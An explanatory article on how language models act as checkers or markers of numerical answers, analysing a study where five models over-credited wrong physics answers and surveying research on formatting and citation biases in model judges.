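# Why language models accept numerically wrong answers when they have no reference solution

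## What does a language model do when it checks an answer?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A model can judge answers as well as give them: someone shows it a question and an answer, and asks whether the answer is correct or how many marks it earns. A model in this role is a checker, which papers on the subject also call a "judge", "marker" or "verifier". Many of the answers are numbers, such as a force or a dose of radiation. These should be easy to check, because a number is either close enough to the true value or not. But in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found that five leading models gave full marks to some physics answers that human markers had scored zero.

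### Where models check answers, and why the solution is often missing

The most familiar use of a language model to check answers is marking students' work. Singapore's education ministry has a tool that helps teachers give feedback on essays, according to Tushara's *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026). In British universities, the usual proposal is for a model to mark first and an academic to check the mark and sign it off, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026). England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, describes a supporting role as more promising, with the model monitoring the quality of human marking.

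AI developers use checkers on a larger scale to grade benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for comparing models, because grading every answer by hand is slow and expensive. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark of expert-level science, used GPT-5 to score the attempts instead of human experts. Checkers also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In mathematics, a model is conventionally rewarded when its final answer matches a known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a second model to score proofs without reference solutions, and used its scores as the reward. A checker's mistakes do more harm here than in an exam, because training reinforces them.

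People also run second checks on work that matters in its own right. In radiotherapy, the professional guideline TG-114 recommends a second calculation, with an independent algorithm and independent data, before each treatment. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tests whether language models can do such calculations and find errors in them. In research, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines the theoretical results in a manuscript before submission, and *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one that searches published AI papers for mathematical errors and miscalculations.

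Checking an answer is simplest with a reference solution, meaning a worked solution or final answer that everyone accepts as correct. Often none is available. Sometimes a solution exists but is withheld. Durham University does not release the solutions to its physics exams, and Yeadon and colleagues expect many departments to be in the same position because they need to keep their questions secure. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark made entirely of unsolved questions, where models can only screen candidate answers before people review them. More everyday examples are a radiotherapy plan or a new manuscript, where nobody has worked out that particular result before. Blind checking means checking with only the question and the answer in view.

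### Three ways to reach a verdict

A checker that has a reference solution can compare the candidate answer with it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the verdict v depends on the question q, the reference r and the candidate answer c. In a typical example, *StudyBench* (2026) instructs its physics grader to decide only whether the student's final answer is equivalent to the reference, allowing for unit conversion, reasonable rounding and different algebraic forms, and to ignore the quality of the derivation. This takes some skill, because the checker must recognize that 0.5 km and 500 m are the same answer, but it does not require the checker to solve the problem.

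Without a reference solution, the checker can recompute the answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a checker with no reference has to do something like this in effect, because it needs some standard of correctness to judge against. Recomputation is only as reliable as the new solution. It also misses shared errors, which are mistakes or assumptions that the checker would make too if it solved the problem itself.

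The easiest way to check an answer is by its surface plausibility, which means judging, without calculating anything, whether its layout, notation and units look right and whether the size of the number is believable. People often do this too, and it is sometimes reasonable.

If the answer comes with written working, the checker can also go through it line by line. This is not quite a fourth method, because the checker faces the same choice at every line. It can redo the multiplication in step 4, for example, or accept the step because it looks like a multiplication done properly.

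In direct-output marking, a model gives only a verdict or mark, with no written working before it. One of the blind-checking prompts in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), for example, supplies a question and a response, asks for a single "0" or "1", and forbids any justification. The verdict alone does not show how the model reached it, since a "1" could follow from a correct recomputation or from the response's tidy formatting.

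### One wrong answer, checked three ways

Here is an invented example. A steel wire 2.0 m long has a cross-section of 1.0 mm² and carries a load of 120 N. Steel has a stiffness (its Young's modulus, E) of 2.0 × 10¹¹ Pa. How far does the wire stretch? The stretch is the load times the length, divided by the area times the stiffness:

FL / AE = (120 × 2.0) / (1.0 × 10⁻⁶ × 2.0 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10⁻³ m, or 1.2 mm.

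A student uses the right formula but converts 1 mm² to 10⁻⁷ m² instead of 10⁻⁶ m². The student writes "Stretch = FL/AE = 1.2 × 10⁻² m", which is 12 mm, ten times the correct value.

A checker with a reference solution can find the error by *comparison*. The reference answer is 1.2 × 10⁻³ m and the student's is 1.2 × 10⁻² m, so the checker can see that the exponents differ without knowing anything about steel.

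*Recomputation* also catches the error if the checker converts the area correctly. If the checker also takes 1 mm² to be 10⁻⁷ m², it gets 12 mm too and accepts the answer because the two results match.

The answer probably passes a check for *surface plausibility*. The formula is right, metres are the right unit for a stretch, and two significant figures match the data. Most readers will find a 12 mm stretch reasonable for a two-metre wire. An engineer might object, since 12 mm is 0.6% of the wire's length and ordinary steel starts to deform permanently well before that. But the engineer would have had little reason to object if the student had made the opposite error and written 0.12 mm.

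### How much does a plausible answer tell the checker?

The wire example shows that the parts of surface plausibility deserve different weight. A feature is evidence of correctness to the extent that it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 98 of 100 right answers and 90 of 100 wrong ones have the correct unit. A checker that starts out 50% confident that an answer is right should become about 52% confident after seeing a correct unit. If 95 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones have a believable size, seeing a believable size should instead raise its confidence from 50% to about 66%.

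A correct unit is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the most common errors, such as multiplying by ten, dropping a factor of two or mistyping a digit, change only the number. An incorrect unit is rare but is a good reason for suspicion, since on the same figures it is five times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Tidy notation is even weaker evidence than a correct unit, at least when the answer comes from another language model, which will produce neat scientific notation whether or not its arithmetic is right.

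A plausible size is evidence that a number is correct, and the test for it can be made quite exact. Nusrat defines a checker that does no calculation. For each type of problem, it takes 2,000 correct answers, finds the range that holds the middle 95% of them, and flags any result outside that range. It therefore wrongly flags about one correct answer in twenty. It catches more errors when the range is narrow. A kettle boils within a few minutes, so a tenfold error that gives 40 minutes stands out. A wire can reasonably stretch by anything from a fraction of a millimetre to a centimetre or more, so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten can still fall within the range.

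### Measuring a checker

Before anyone can count a checker's mistakes, there has to be a rule for which answers are wrong. For numbers the rule is usually a tolerance band, the distance from the reference value within which an answer still counts as correct:

|x − g| ≤ b|g|

Here x is the answer, g is the reference value and b is the permitted relative error. With g = 1.2 mm and b = 1%, anything from 1.188 to 1.212 mm passes. The band has to be wide enough to allow for rounding, and Nusrat sets it at 0.5% to 2% depending on the type of calculation. The check therefore misses any error smaller than the band. With a 1% band, for example, a student who uses the wrong method by leaving out a 0.3% correction will still pass.

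A checker can then go wrong in two directions. Over-crediting is accepting a wrong answer, or giving it more marks than it earns. Under-crediting is rejecting a correct answer, or giving it fewer marks than it earns. Two rates keep track of them when the verdict is simply right or wrong:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker calls wrong.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the checker calls wrong.

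A checker's overall accuracy, meaning how often its verdict is right, is a poor measure of how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and 10 are wrong, and take three invented checkers. The first accepts every answer, so 90 of its verdicts are right. The second rejects every answer, so 10 are right. The third catches 8 of the 10 wrong answers but also rejects 9 of the 90 right ones, so 89 are right. The first is therefore more accurate than the third, though it catches no wrong answers.

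| Checker | Verdicts that are right | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Does some checking | 89% | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The checker that accepts every answer without looking at it scores 90%, higher than the one that catches most of the errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern as "High agreement, low detection." A high detection rate alone isn't evidence of a good checker either, since a checker that rejects every answer catches every error.

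The last two columns combine both rates. Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, which equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank checkers in the same order. Random guessing gets a J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however many of the answers are right.

J also matters when a checker is used to compare models, because the measured difference between their error rates is the true difference multiplied by J (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*). Suppose one model gets 10% of a benchmark wrong and another gets 30% wrong. The third checker in the table would flag 17% of the first model's answers (out of every 100, 80% of the 10 wrong ones plus 10% of the 90 right ones) and 31% of the second's. The true gap of 20 points becomes 14, which is 20 times 0.70.

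How far to trust a single alarm also depends on how rare errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 calculations of which only 10 are wrong, it catches 8 of the errors and raises 99 false alarms on the other 990 calculations, so about one alarm in thirteen is real. In a hospital or an engineering office, where most calculations are right, a false-alarm rate that sounds modest can make the real errors hard to find among the false alarms.

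When a question carries several marks, researchers often report the fractional error, which is the average gap between the checker's mark and the human mark, divided by the marks available. If the human gives 2 out of 5 and the checker gives 4, the fractional error on that answer is 0.4. This puts questions worth different numbers of marks on one scale, but it ignores direction, so a checker that is too generous by 0.1 and one that is too harsh by 0.1 get the same figure. Averaging also hides rare large errors. A checker that gives full marks to one worthless answer in ten and marks the other nine perfectly has a fractional error of only 0.1.

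Chen and colleagues propose a model of how well recomputation should do on these measures. The checker solves the problem itself, gets it right with probability c, and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Its false-alarm rate is therefore 1 − c. Let ρ be the probability that, when the answer being checked is wrong, the checker has made the same error and reached the same answer. Its detection rate is then 1 − ρ, and J is c − ρ.

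For numerical answers, ρ would be negligible if errors were independent, since two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number. A checker that solves 80% of the problems would then catch nearly every error, and its weakness would be rejecting correct answers to the 20% it cannot solve. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. On a question where the checker is right 30% of the time and repeats the answerer's mistake 40% of the time, J is −0.1, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Chen and colleagues restrict the model to cases where the checker has no other way to test the answer. Where a quick test of the units or of a limiting case would expose the error, a checker can do better than its own ability to solve the problem suggests.

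## What happened when five models marked physics answers without the solutions?

In Chen and colleagues' model, a checker can do the whole calculation and still accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the answerer. Yeadon and colleagues at Durham University, who found five language models giving full marks to answers worth nothing, offer a simpler explanation for their result, which is that the models did not verify the calculation. Their study compares the models with human markers on nearly 2,000 physics questions and quotes two of the wrong answers in enough detail for readers to rework them.

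### Who wrote the answers and who marked them

Of the 1,151 school and textbook questions in the study, 350 come from GCSE papers (taken in England at about 16), 370 from A-level papers (taken at about 18), and 431 from introductory university textbooks. Another 771 come from Durham's physics exams.

AI wrote all the answers. Durham had no student answers to the school and textbook questions because it does not teach them directly. For the exam questions, Yeadon and colleagues cite exam integrity as their reason for not using students' scripts. The results therefore concern mistakes made by language models. These may differ from students' mistakes, and another language model is more likely to share them.

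The school and textbook answers come from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was old by 2026. In *The impact of AI in physics education*, Yeadon and Hardy (2024) had given it 1,337 questions. It earned 83% of the marks at GCSE, 64% at A-level and 37% on university textbook questions, so its answers include plenty of wrong ones to test a marker on. When it added, subtracted, multiplied or divided two whole numbers, it was exactly right 52% of the time and within 5% of the right result 76% of the time. About half of its wrong results were therefore within 5% of the right one, close enough to look plausible in size.

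GPT-3.5's answers can include working as well as a result. *The Impact of AI in Physics Education* (Yeadon and Hardy, 2023), the preprint of Yeadon and Hardy's paper, includes the sample answers they gave the model to imitate in one of their three prompting styles. In one sample, a car accelerates from 12 to 21 m/s in 6.0 s. The answer calculates the acceleration, 1.5 m/s², then uses the standard formula for distance to get 99 m. A marker can follow the steps in an answer like this without solving the problem from scratch.

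Three people marked the school and textbook answers, and the majority's mark counted as the true one. The academics who had set the exam questions marked the exam answers, with one marker for each. To measure disagreement between human markers, Yeadon and colleagues compared each of the three markers with the majority and found an average fractional error of 0.051. This slightly understates human error, since each marker's own mark helps to decide the majority, but it gives an idea of how close a careful marker comes.

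The five models are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from late 2025. Each received the question, the answer and the number of marks available, with instructions to act as an expert university physics examiner, to assess scientific correctness and not to assume access to a mark scheme. It had to return only a whole number of marks.

This is direct-output marking as well as blind checking, because the prompt does not ask for a calculation or leave room to write one down. Yeadon and colleagues chose this format because AI companies build written reasoning into their models in different ways, and they could not hold the amount of reasoning constant across all five. They expect the format to somewhat understate what the models can do. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3.2 made smaller errors when it reasoned step by step before giving its mark.

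### How close did the models come to the human marks?

The fractional errors under blind marking, to two decimal places, were:

| Marker | School and textbook questions | University exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Average of the five models' marks | 0.13 | 0.22 |
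| Human markers against their majority | 0.05 | no figure |

On the school and textbook questions, the best model's error is nearly twice the human error, and the worst model's is more than three times as large. Every model's error is larger on the exam questions, probably partly because exam answers have more steps. Error rises with the number of marks available, though this accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between questions. Some of the gap will also come from the inconsistency of the single human marker.

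Averaging the five models' marks hardly helps. An average cancels mistakes that different models make on different answers, so the small gain suggests that several models make many of the same mistakes.

The models were better at ranking answers by quality. Yeadon and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and the humans rank the answers the same way and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Under blind marking, the correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 on the school and textbook questions and from 0.61 to 0.69 on the exams. The marks were also fairly stable. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the school and textbook answers five times, 89% received the same mark every time.

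These results don't resemble those of a checker that accepts every answer. GPT-3.5 came close to that when Yeadon and Hardy had it mark its own answers. It gave them 95% of the available marks on average, while human markers gave 52%, even though it had the official solutions.

Most of Claude's error when marking without the solutions probably came from being too generous to flawed answers. Its average error was 0.13 across all 1,151 school and textbook answers, but only 0.04 on the 652 that earned full marks from the humans. Its error on the other 499 must therefore have averaged about a quarter of the available marks. Errors on full-mark answers can only be too harsh, and errors on zero-mark answers can only be too generous. Errors on answers with partial marks can go either way, so the averages don't give an exact split.

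### Thirteen wrong answers that every model accepted

To see what kinds of mistake were behind the averages, Yeadon and colleagues picked out the school and textbook answers on which all five models gave the same mark and completely disagreed with the humans. Every model gave full marks to 13 answers that the humans had given zero.

All 13 are short numerical answers worth a single mark. According to Yeadon and colleagues, the answers have suitable units, scientific notation and a believable but wrong number, often because of a factor-of-ten error, a missing unit conversion or a misapplied physical assumption. They think the models took the answers at face value and did not check the calculation. On this account, a model without a reference solution judges an answer by how plausible it looks.

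The explanation seems reasonable, and people make the same kind of mistake. Yeadon and Hardy describe an earlier experiment in which physics students rated ChatGPT's answers to questions beyond their level about as highly as answers written by researchers.

The count of 13 includes only answers that fooled all five models, so it does not show how often any one model accepts wrong answers. Calculating a rate would also require the number of answers that humans scored zero, which Yeadon and colleagues do not report.

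Yeadon and Hardy's other figures suggest that the 13 were between about 3% and 5% of the zero-scored answers. At most 499 answers can have scored zero, because the other 652 earned full marks. A lower estimate of that number comes from the 431 textbook questions, which seem to be from the three books whose answers they marked simply right or wrong. If GPT-3.5 scored about 37% on these, as it did on university questions overall, it got roughly 270 of them wrong.

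The 13 unanimous cases are useful examples, but a single model must over-credit answers much more often than that. Each of the 13 adds an error of one whole question's marks to Claude's total. Claude's total error on the 499 imperfect answers is about 120 times that size, so the 13 account for only about a tenth of it.

The models also made the opposite mistake. On nine answers, all five gave zero where the humans gave full marks. Some of the questions ask for a rough estimate, such as how many books a library can hold, and have no single right number. Others ask for an explanation that a student can phrase in several ways. In a third group, the answer differs from the textbook's only by rounding, and Yeadon and colleagues suggest the models required an exact match.

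This suggestion does not fit well with their account of the 13. Blind marking provides no textbook value, so a model that requires an exact match must have its own value, and the obvious way to get one is to do the calculation. One of their examples is even harder to explain. The question asks how much longer a 100 m football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361 yards. A correct calculation gives 9.361, and the figure looks sensible, so neither recomputation nor surface plausibility explains the zero. Some other feature of GPT-3.5's answer may have led the models to reject it.

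### The swimming pool

Yeadon and colleagues quote two of the 13 answers as representative and lightly paraphrase the questions for copyright reasons. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that measures 28.0 m by 8.5 m and is 1.8 m deep. The textbook's answer is 2.8 × 10⁷ N. GPT-3.5's answer was 4,198,320 N, less than a sixth of that.

An error of this size might look like a slip with a power of ten, but it is not one. The pressure that water exerts at a given depth is its density times the strength of gravity times the depth:

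1,000 × 9.8 × 1.8 = 17,640 Pa

Multiplying by the area of the bottom gives the force:

28.0 × 8.5 × 17,640 = 4,198,320 N

This matches GPT-3.5's answer to the last digit. It is the weight of the water in the pool, about 428 tonnes, and the arithmetic is correct.

The textbook gets a larger number because it also counts the air. The atmosphere presses on the surface of the water with about 101,300 Pa, and the water passes this pressure on to the bottom. The total pressure is then 118,940 Pa, and the force is

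28.0 × 8.5 × 118,940 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁷ N

The air contributes nearly six times as much as the water. GPT-3.5 left it out, and that is its only mistake.

Whether to include the air depends on how one reads "total force". The original question is clearer than the paraphrase because it asks for "the total force and the absolute pressure" on the bottom, and absolute pressure includes the atmosphere by definition. The worked solution on Giancoli Answers, a site that explains the textbook's problems, adds the atmospheric pressure without comment. But people hesitate here too. Melvin H. (2014), a physics tutor on Wyzant, warned that a nearly identical question about a slightly different pool might be a trick question, and gave both results, 4.66 million newtons for the water alone and 28.7 million with the air.

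Even a marker judging only by appearance would have had at least a small reason to object to the answer. As Yeadon and colleagues quote it, the answer has no scientific notation and gives seven significant figures, although the question gives the width and depth to only two.

### The evaporated water

In the other published example, a man consumes 3,000 kcal of food in a day and loses half of this energy by evaporating water. How much water evaporates? The textbook's answer is 2.59 kg, and GPT-3.5 answered 2.76 kg.

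The calculation divides the energy by the latent heat of vaporization, which is the energy needed to turn a kilogram of liquid water into vapour. Half of 3,000 kcal is 1,500 kcal, or about 6.28 MJ. The latent heat depends on the temperature. In cooler water the molecules have less energy of their own, so evaporation takes more heat. At boiling point the latent heat is about 2.26 MJ/kg, which gives

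6.28 / 2.26 ≈ 2.78 kg

At body temperature it is about 2.43 MJ/kg, or 580 kcal/kg. Dividing the 1,500 kcal by this gives

1,500 / 580 ≈ 2.59 kg

The textbook therefore uses the value for body temperature, and GPT-3.5 appears to have used the value for boiling water. Its answer is a little under 1% below 2.78 kg and nearly 7% above 2.59 kg. The match with 2.78 kg is less exact than the match for the pool, so GPT-3.5 may have started from a slightly different constant or made a small error in the division.

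The value at body temperature is the better choice because sweat does not boil. The wording of the original question, as College Physics Answers reproduces it, suggests this, since the man uses most of the energy "to maintain body temperature" and loses water "through breathing and sweating". But most people learn the boiling-point value. The textbook's own chapter on the subject, OpenStax's *14.3 Phase Change and Latent Heat*, gives 2,256 kJ/kg for water at 100 °C in the text. Its table of latent heats lists 2,430 kJ/kg, or 580 kcal/kg, in the row for water, beside the boiling point, and a footnote explains that this is the value at body temperature. A student would get 2.78 kg using the number in the text and the official answer using the one in the table.

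### Did the models skip the calculation or repeat the mistake?

If one of the five models had ignored how the pool answer looked and solved the problem itself, counting only the water, it would have obtained 4,198,320 N. This is exactly GPT-3.5's answer, so the model would have had good reason to award the mark with confidence. Similarly, a model that used the boiling-point value would have obtained 2.78 kg and accepted 2.76 kg as a rounding difference. Recomputation would have caught these errors only if the model had started from a better assumption than GPT-3.5 did. Chen and colleagues use ρ for the chance that the checker repeats the answerer's error, and it could be high on these questions.

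A shared assumption therefore explains the two examples at least as well as a failure to calculate does. In the pool example, the models missed that GPT-3.5 had calculated the wrong thing. Verifying its calculation would have confirmed it, so "failure to verify the calculation" is not a good description of what went wrong.

The original wording of the questions is some evidence against a shared assumption, if the models saw it. One question included the cue "absolute pressure" and the other "body temperature". All five models would have had to overlook both cues, though they are far stronger at physics than GPT-3.5. A model that skipped the calculation would have had no reason to use the cues.

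The models may also have done something in between, which was to check the working they were given. If GPT-3.5's answer to the pool question showed its working, a model could have gone through it line by line, recognized a standard formula, seen that the numbers were in the right places and found nothing to correct. It might even have redone the multiplication. But without solving the problem independently, it would have accepted GPT-3.5's choice of what to include.

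The study cannot separate these possibilities because a mark alone is compatible with all of them. Yeadon and colleagues recorded no reasoning, and they did not vary an answer's format while keeping its number fixed, which would have shown whether appearance mattered. Asking each model to solve the pool problem from scratch would also help. If it answered 4.2 million newtons, a shared assumption would be the likely explanation. Another test would be to change only one digit, making the answer 4,798,320 N. A model that judged by appearance would accept the altered number as readily as the original, while one that did the calculation should reject it.

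Surface plausibility is unlikely to explain blind marking in general. Most of GPT-3.5's wrong answers presumably had tidy notation and suitable units, just as the 13 did. Models that marked on these features alone would have given nearly all of them full marks, and their rankings could not have agreed with the humans' as well as they did. The models must have used something besides format, but not necessarily arithmetic, since a model could detect a wrong formula without calculating anything.

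Two examples cannot establish what happened in the other eleven cases, which the paper describes only in general terms. Some of that description favours Yeadon and colleagues' explanation. A competent recalculation should expose an error such as a factor of ten or a missing unit conversion, and five strong models are unlikely to all repeat it. The paper does not say how many of the eleven are errors of this kind, but if most are, the models probably did accept them without calculating.

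The study's supplementary material contains GPT-3.5's full answers, so it should be possible to find out which explanation is right. This would require comparing the 13 answers that got past all five models with GPT-3.5's other wrong answers, not just counting the shared assumptions among the 13. If the models were judging by appearances, arithmetic slips should be about as common in the 13 as in GPT-3.5's other tidy but wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 made such slips often. If the models were recalculating, they would have caught most of the slips, so the 13 should mainly combine correct arithmetic with a wrong assumption. Both published examples fit this second pattern, but Yeadon and colleagues chose them as illustrations, not at random.

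If the models accepted the wrong answers because they skipped the calculation, making them do it should help. If they shared GPT-3.5's assumption, recalculating would only make the wrong verdict look better supported. Yeadon and colleagues found that disagreement between the five models was a good warning of error on the school and textbook questions, but all five agreed on these 13 answers, so consulting more models would not have helped.

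## Does the look of an answer sway the checker?

Yeadon and colleagues never showed a model the same number in two formats, so we can't tell from their results whether tidy notation helped the 13 over-credited answers gain marks. Other researchers have changed the look of an answer without changing whether it was correct. Most of them asked a model to choose between two answers, which is easier than marking one, and none used physics calculations.

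### Two answers with the same content

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of responses with identical content, one in markdown (which produces headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose. The models could declare a tie, which was always the right verdict. Each model's score was the share of pairs where it chose markdown minus the share where it chose prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. Only GPT-4o came close to neutral, at +0.10.

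Markdown may simply be easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models with a strong preference. The human figure is rough, but the gap is probably too large to be due to sampling chance.

Length had a less consistent effect. When one response was nearly three times as long as the other without being better, Llama (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favoured the longer one, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). All five models usually made the right choice when the shorter response was incomplete.

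These preferences show that format can decide a choice when the content does not. Format may similarly sway a checker that has not worked out the answer. But these are preferences about quality, and a model that favors answers with headings might still reject one with a wrong number.

In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), models compared a plain answer with the same answer with a bullet point in front of it, and the size of the measured preference depended on the answer's length. A result measured on whole paragraphs may therefore not apply to an answer as short as "1.2 × 10⁻³ m".

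### A well-presented wrong answer against a plain right one

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, paired a right and a wrong solution to each of 500 school maths problems and gave the wrong one the better formatting. A language model rewrote the wrong solution in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, with a heading for each step and a box around the result. It reduced the right solution to plain text. In one example, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the question is how many fruits he has. The plain solution correctly finds 290 pears and 490 fruits. The formatted one mistakes the 90 extra pears for all the pears and gives a boxed total of 290.

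Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right solution in 97.6% of the pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. Yin and colleagues did not run the same pairs without the formatting, so some or all of the errors could be ordinary mistakes in maths. Warning the models about attractive formatting did not improve accuracy (96.8%, 94.6% and 90.8%), which suggests that many of the errors were ordinary mistakes.

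Invented citations lowered accuracy more. The questions covered popular misconceptions, such as whether charging a phone past 100% harms it, and the wrong answer cited a paper that does not exist. Claude chose the right answer in 78.8% of the pairs, gpt-oss in 71.2% and Gemma in 51.0%. This time, a warning raised accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points. A confident tone had little effect on Claude, which was right in 99.0% of the pairs, while the other two models were right in about 92% to 93%.

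Appearance seems to matter more when the checker cannot easily settle the question itself, which would explain the difference between maths and citations. The fruit problem takes two lines to solve, but a model without a search tool cannot look up a paper. Seeing the solutions in pairs also gave the models help that a blind marker does not get, because if two solutions give different numbers, at least one must be wrong.

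### Are newer models less easily swayed?

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on the same test. The test used pairs of chatbot responses that people had ranked. Another model then added a feature such as a citation to the worse response and removed it from the better one. The table gives the percentage of originally correct choices that became wrong.

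| Checker | Attractive formatting | Greater length | Citations | Confident tone | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.1 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.1 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 10.0 |
| o4-mini | 13.7 | 30.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.4 |

The last column is the most relevant to numerical answers because the added details included figures and technical terms. They swayed GPT-3.5 nearly half the time and the strongest newer models hardly at all. Formatting still changed between 12% and 22% of the newer models' choices.

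Models also change their verdicts at random, which inflates these figures. Across all the kinds of bias in the study, Claude made 384 changes from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5 the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is a much clearer sign of bias. Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better response. This removed pairs whose meaning had changed, but it would also have removed any pair whose formatting led Gemini to prefer the worse response, which would lower the figures.

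*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also suggests that stronger checkers are less easily swayed by appearance, though the effect has not disappeared. Its measure of the effect of harmless padding was 0.547 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

### Marking one answer at a time

Only one of these experiments resembles blind marking. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions, a third of them in maths. They rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in slang, and in the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were told to ignore the writing style and marked every version out of ten without a reference solution.

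Essays written in slang scored an average of 1.90 marks lower with Llama as the grader and 1.20 lower with Qwen. In maths, slang such as "then just divide by 2 and boom x = 4" lowered the score by little or nothing, and the largest penalty from either model for any style was 0.40 marks.

This suggests that checkers don't under-credit correct answers for being untidy, at least on easy problems where nearly every answer got close to full marks. It doesn't show whether they over-credit wrong answers that look tidy, because none of the answers was wrong.

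Unfamiliar notation may affect checkers differently from untidy prose. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as checkers and reports that they occasionally rejected correct solutions to competition maths problems because the notation or derivation was unusual.

### Changing the number and keeping the look

The opposite experiment is to damage the number and leave everything else alone. If checkers mostly respond to appearance, they should barely notice.

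Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested this on summaries of scientific sentences. Some summaries had a number wrong by a factor of ten or more, such as a conversion of 9.2% where the source had 92%. Others had the wrong kind of unit. A third group had a smaller numerical change (48 hours instead of 24), a number attached to the wrong thing, or a reversed comparison. The models saw the source sentence and had to name the type of error. Zhang scored them with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that are right. A perfect score is 1.

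| Checker | Wrong unit | Wrong by ten times or more | Smaller change, wrong object or reversed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The strongest models therefore read digits and units carefully when they are given the true value. Six smaller programs built for fact-checking scored zero on the tenfold errors, although they were given both numbers. That score may be partly an artefact, since such programs usually report only whether a source supports a claim, not the type of error.

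In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested models that had no reference solution. They planted errors in 494 good answers to reasoning questions by changing the result of a calculation, miscopying a number from the question, altering only the final answer, or using a wrong unit or formula. GPT-4 Turbo, marking each answer on its own and giving only a score, gave 22% of the altered answers the same score as the originals. When it also had to explain its score, the figure was 25%, and for three other leading models of the time it was between 41% and 71%.

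Some of the apparent detections must be luck, because GPT-4 Turbo also changed its score for 17% of harmless rewordings when it gave only a score. Even so, it clearly detected most of the planted errors. It did much worse on questions of fact, leaving its score unchanged for 67% of answers with planted errors such as wrong dates (1887 for 1987) and wrong names.

The likely reason is that a planted error in a worked solution contradicts something nearby. If the working gives 42 and the final line is 47, a careful reader can see the problem without knowing the right answer. A wrong date contradicts nothing on the page, and neither does a wrong single-line numerical answer, so the checker can catch that answer only by knowing or working out the true value.

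Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested whether models detect errors in a partial solution that they have to continue. They gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school maths problems, with either a wrong sum or a change of unit. The wrong sums lowered accuracy by 18 points on average and the unit changes by 9. Small models lost the most accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points with the wrong sums and 8 with the unit changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost nothing with either.

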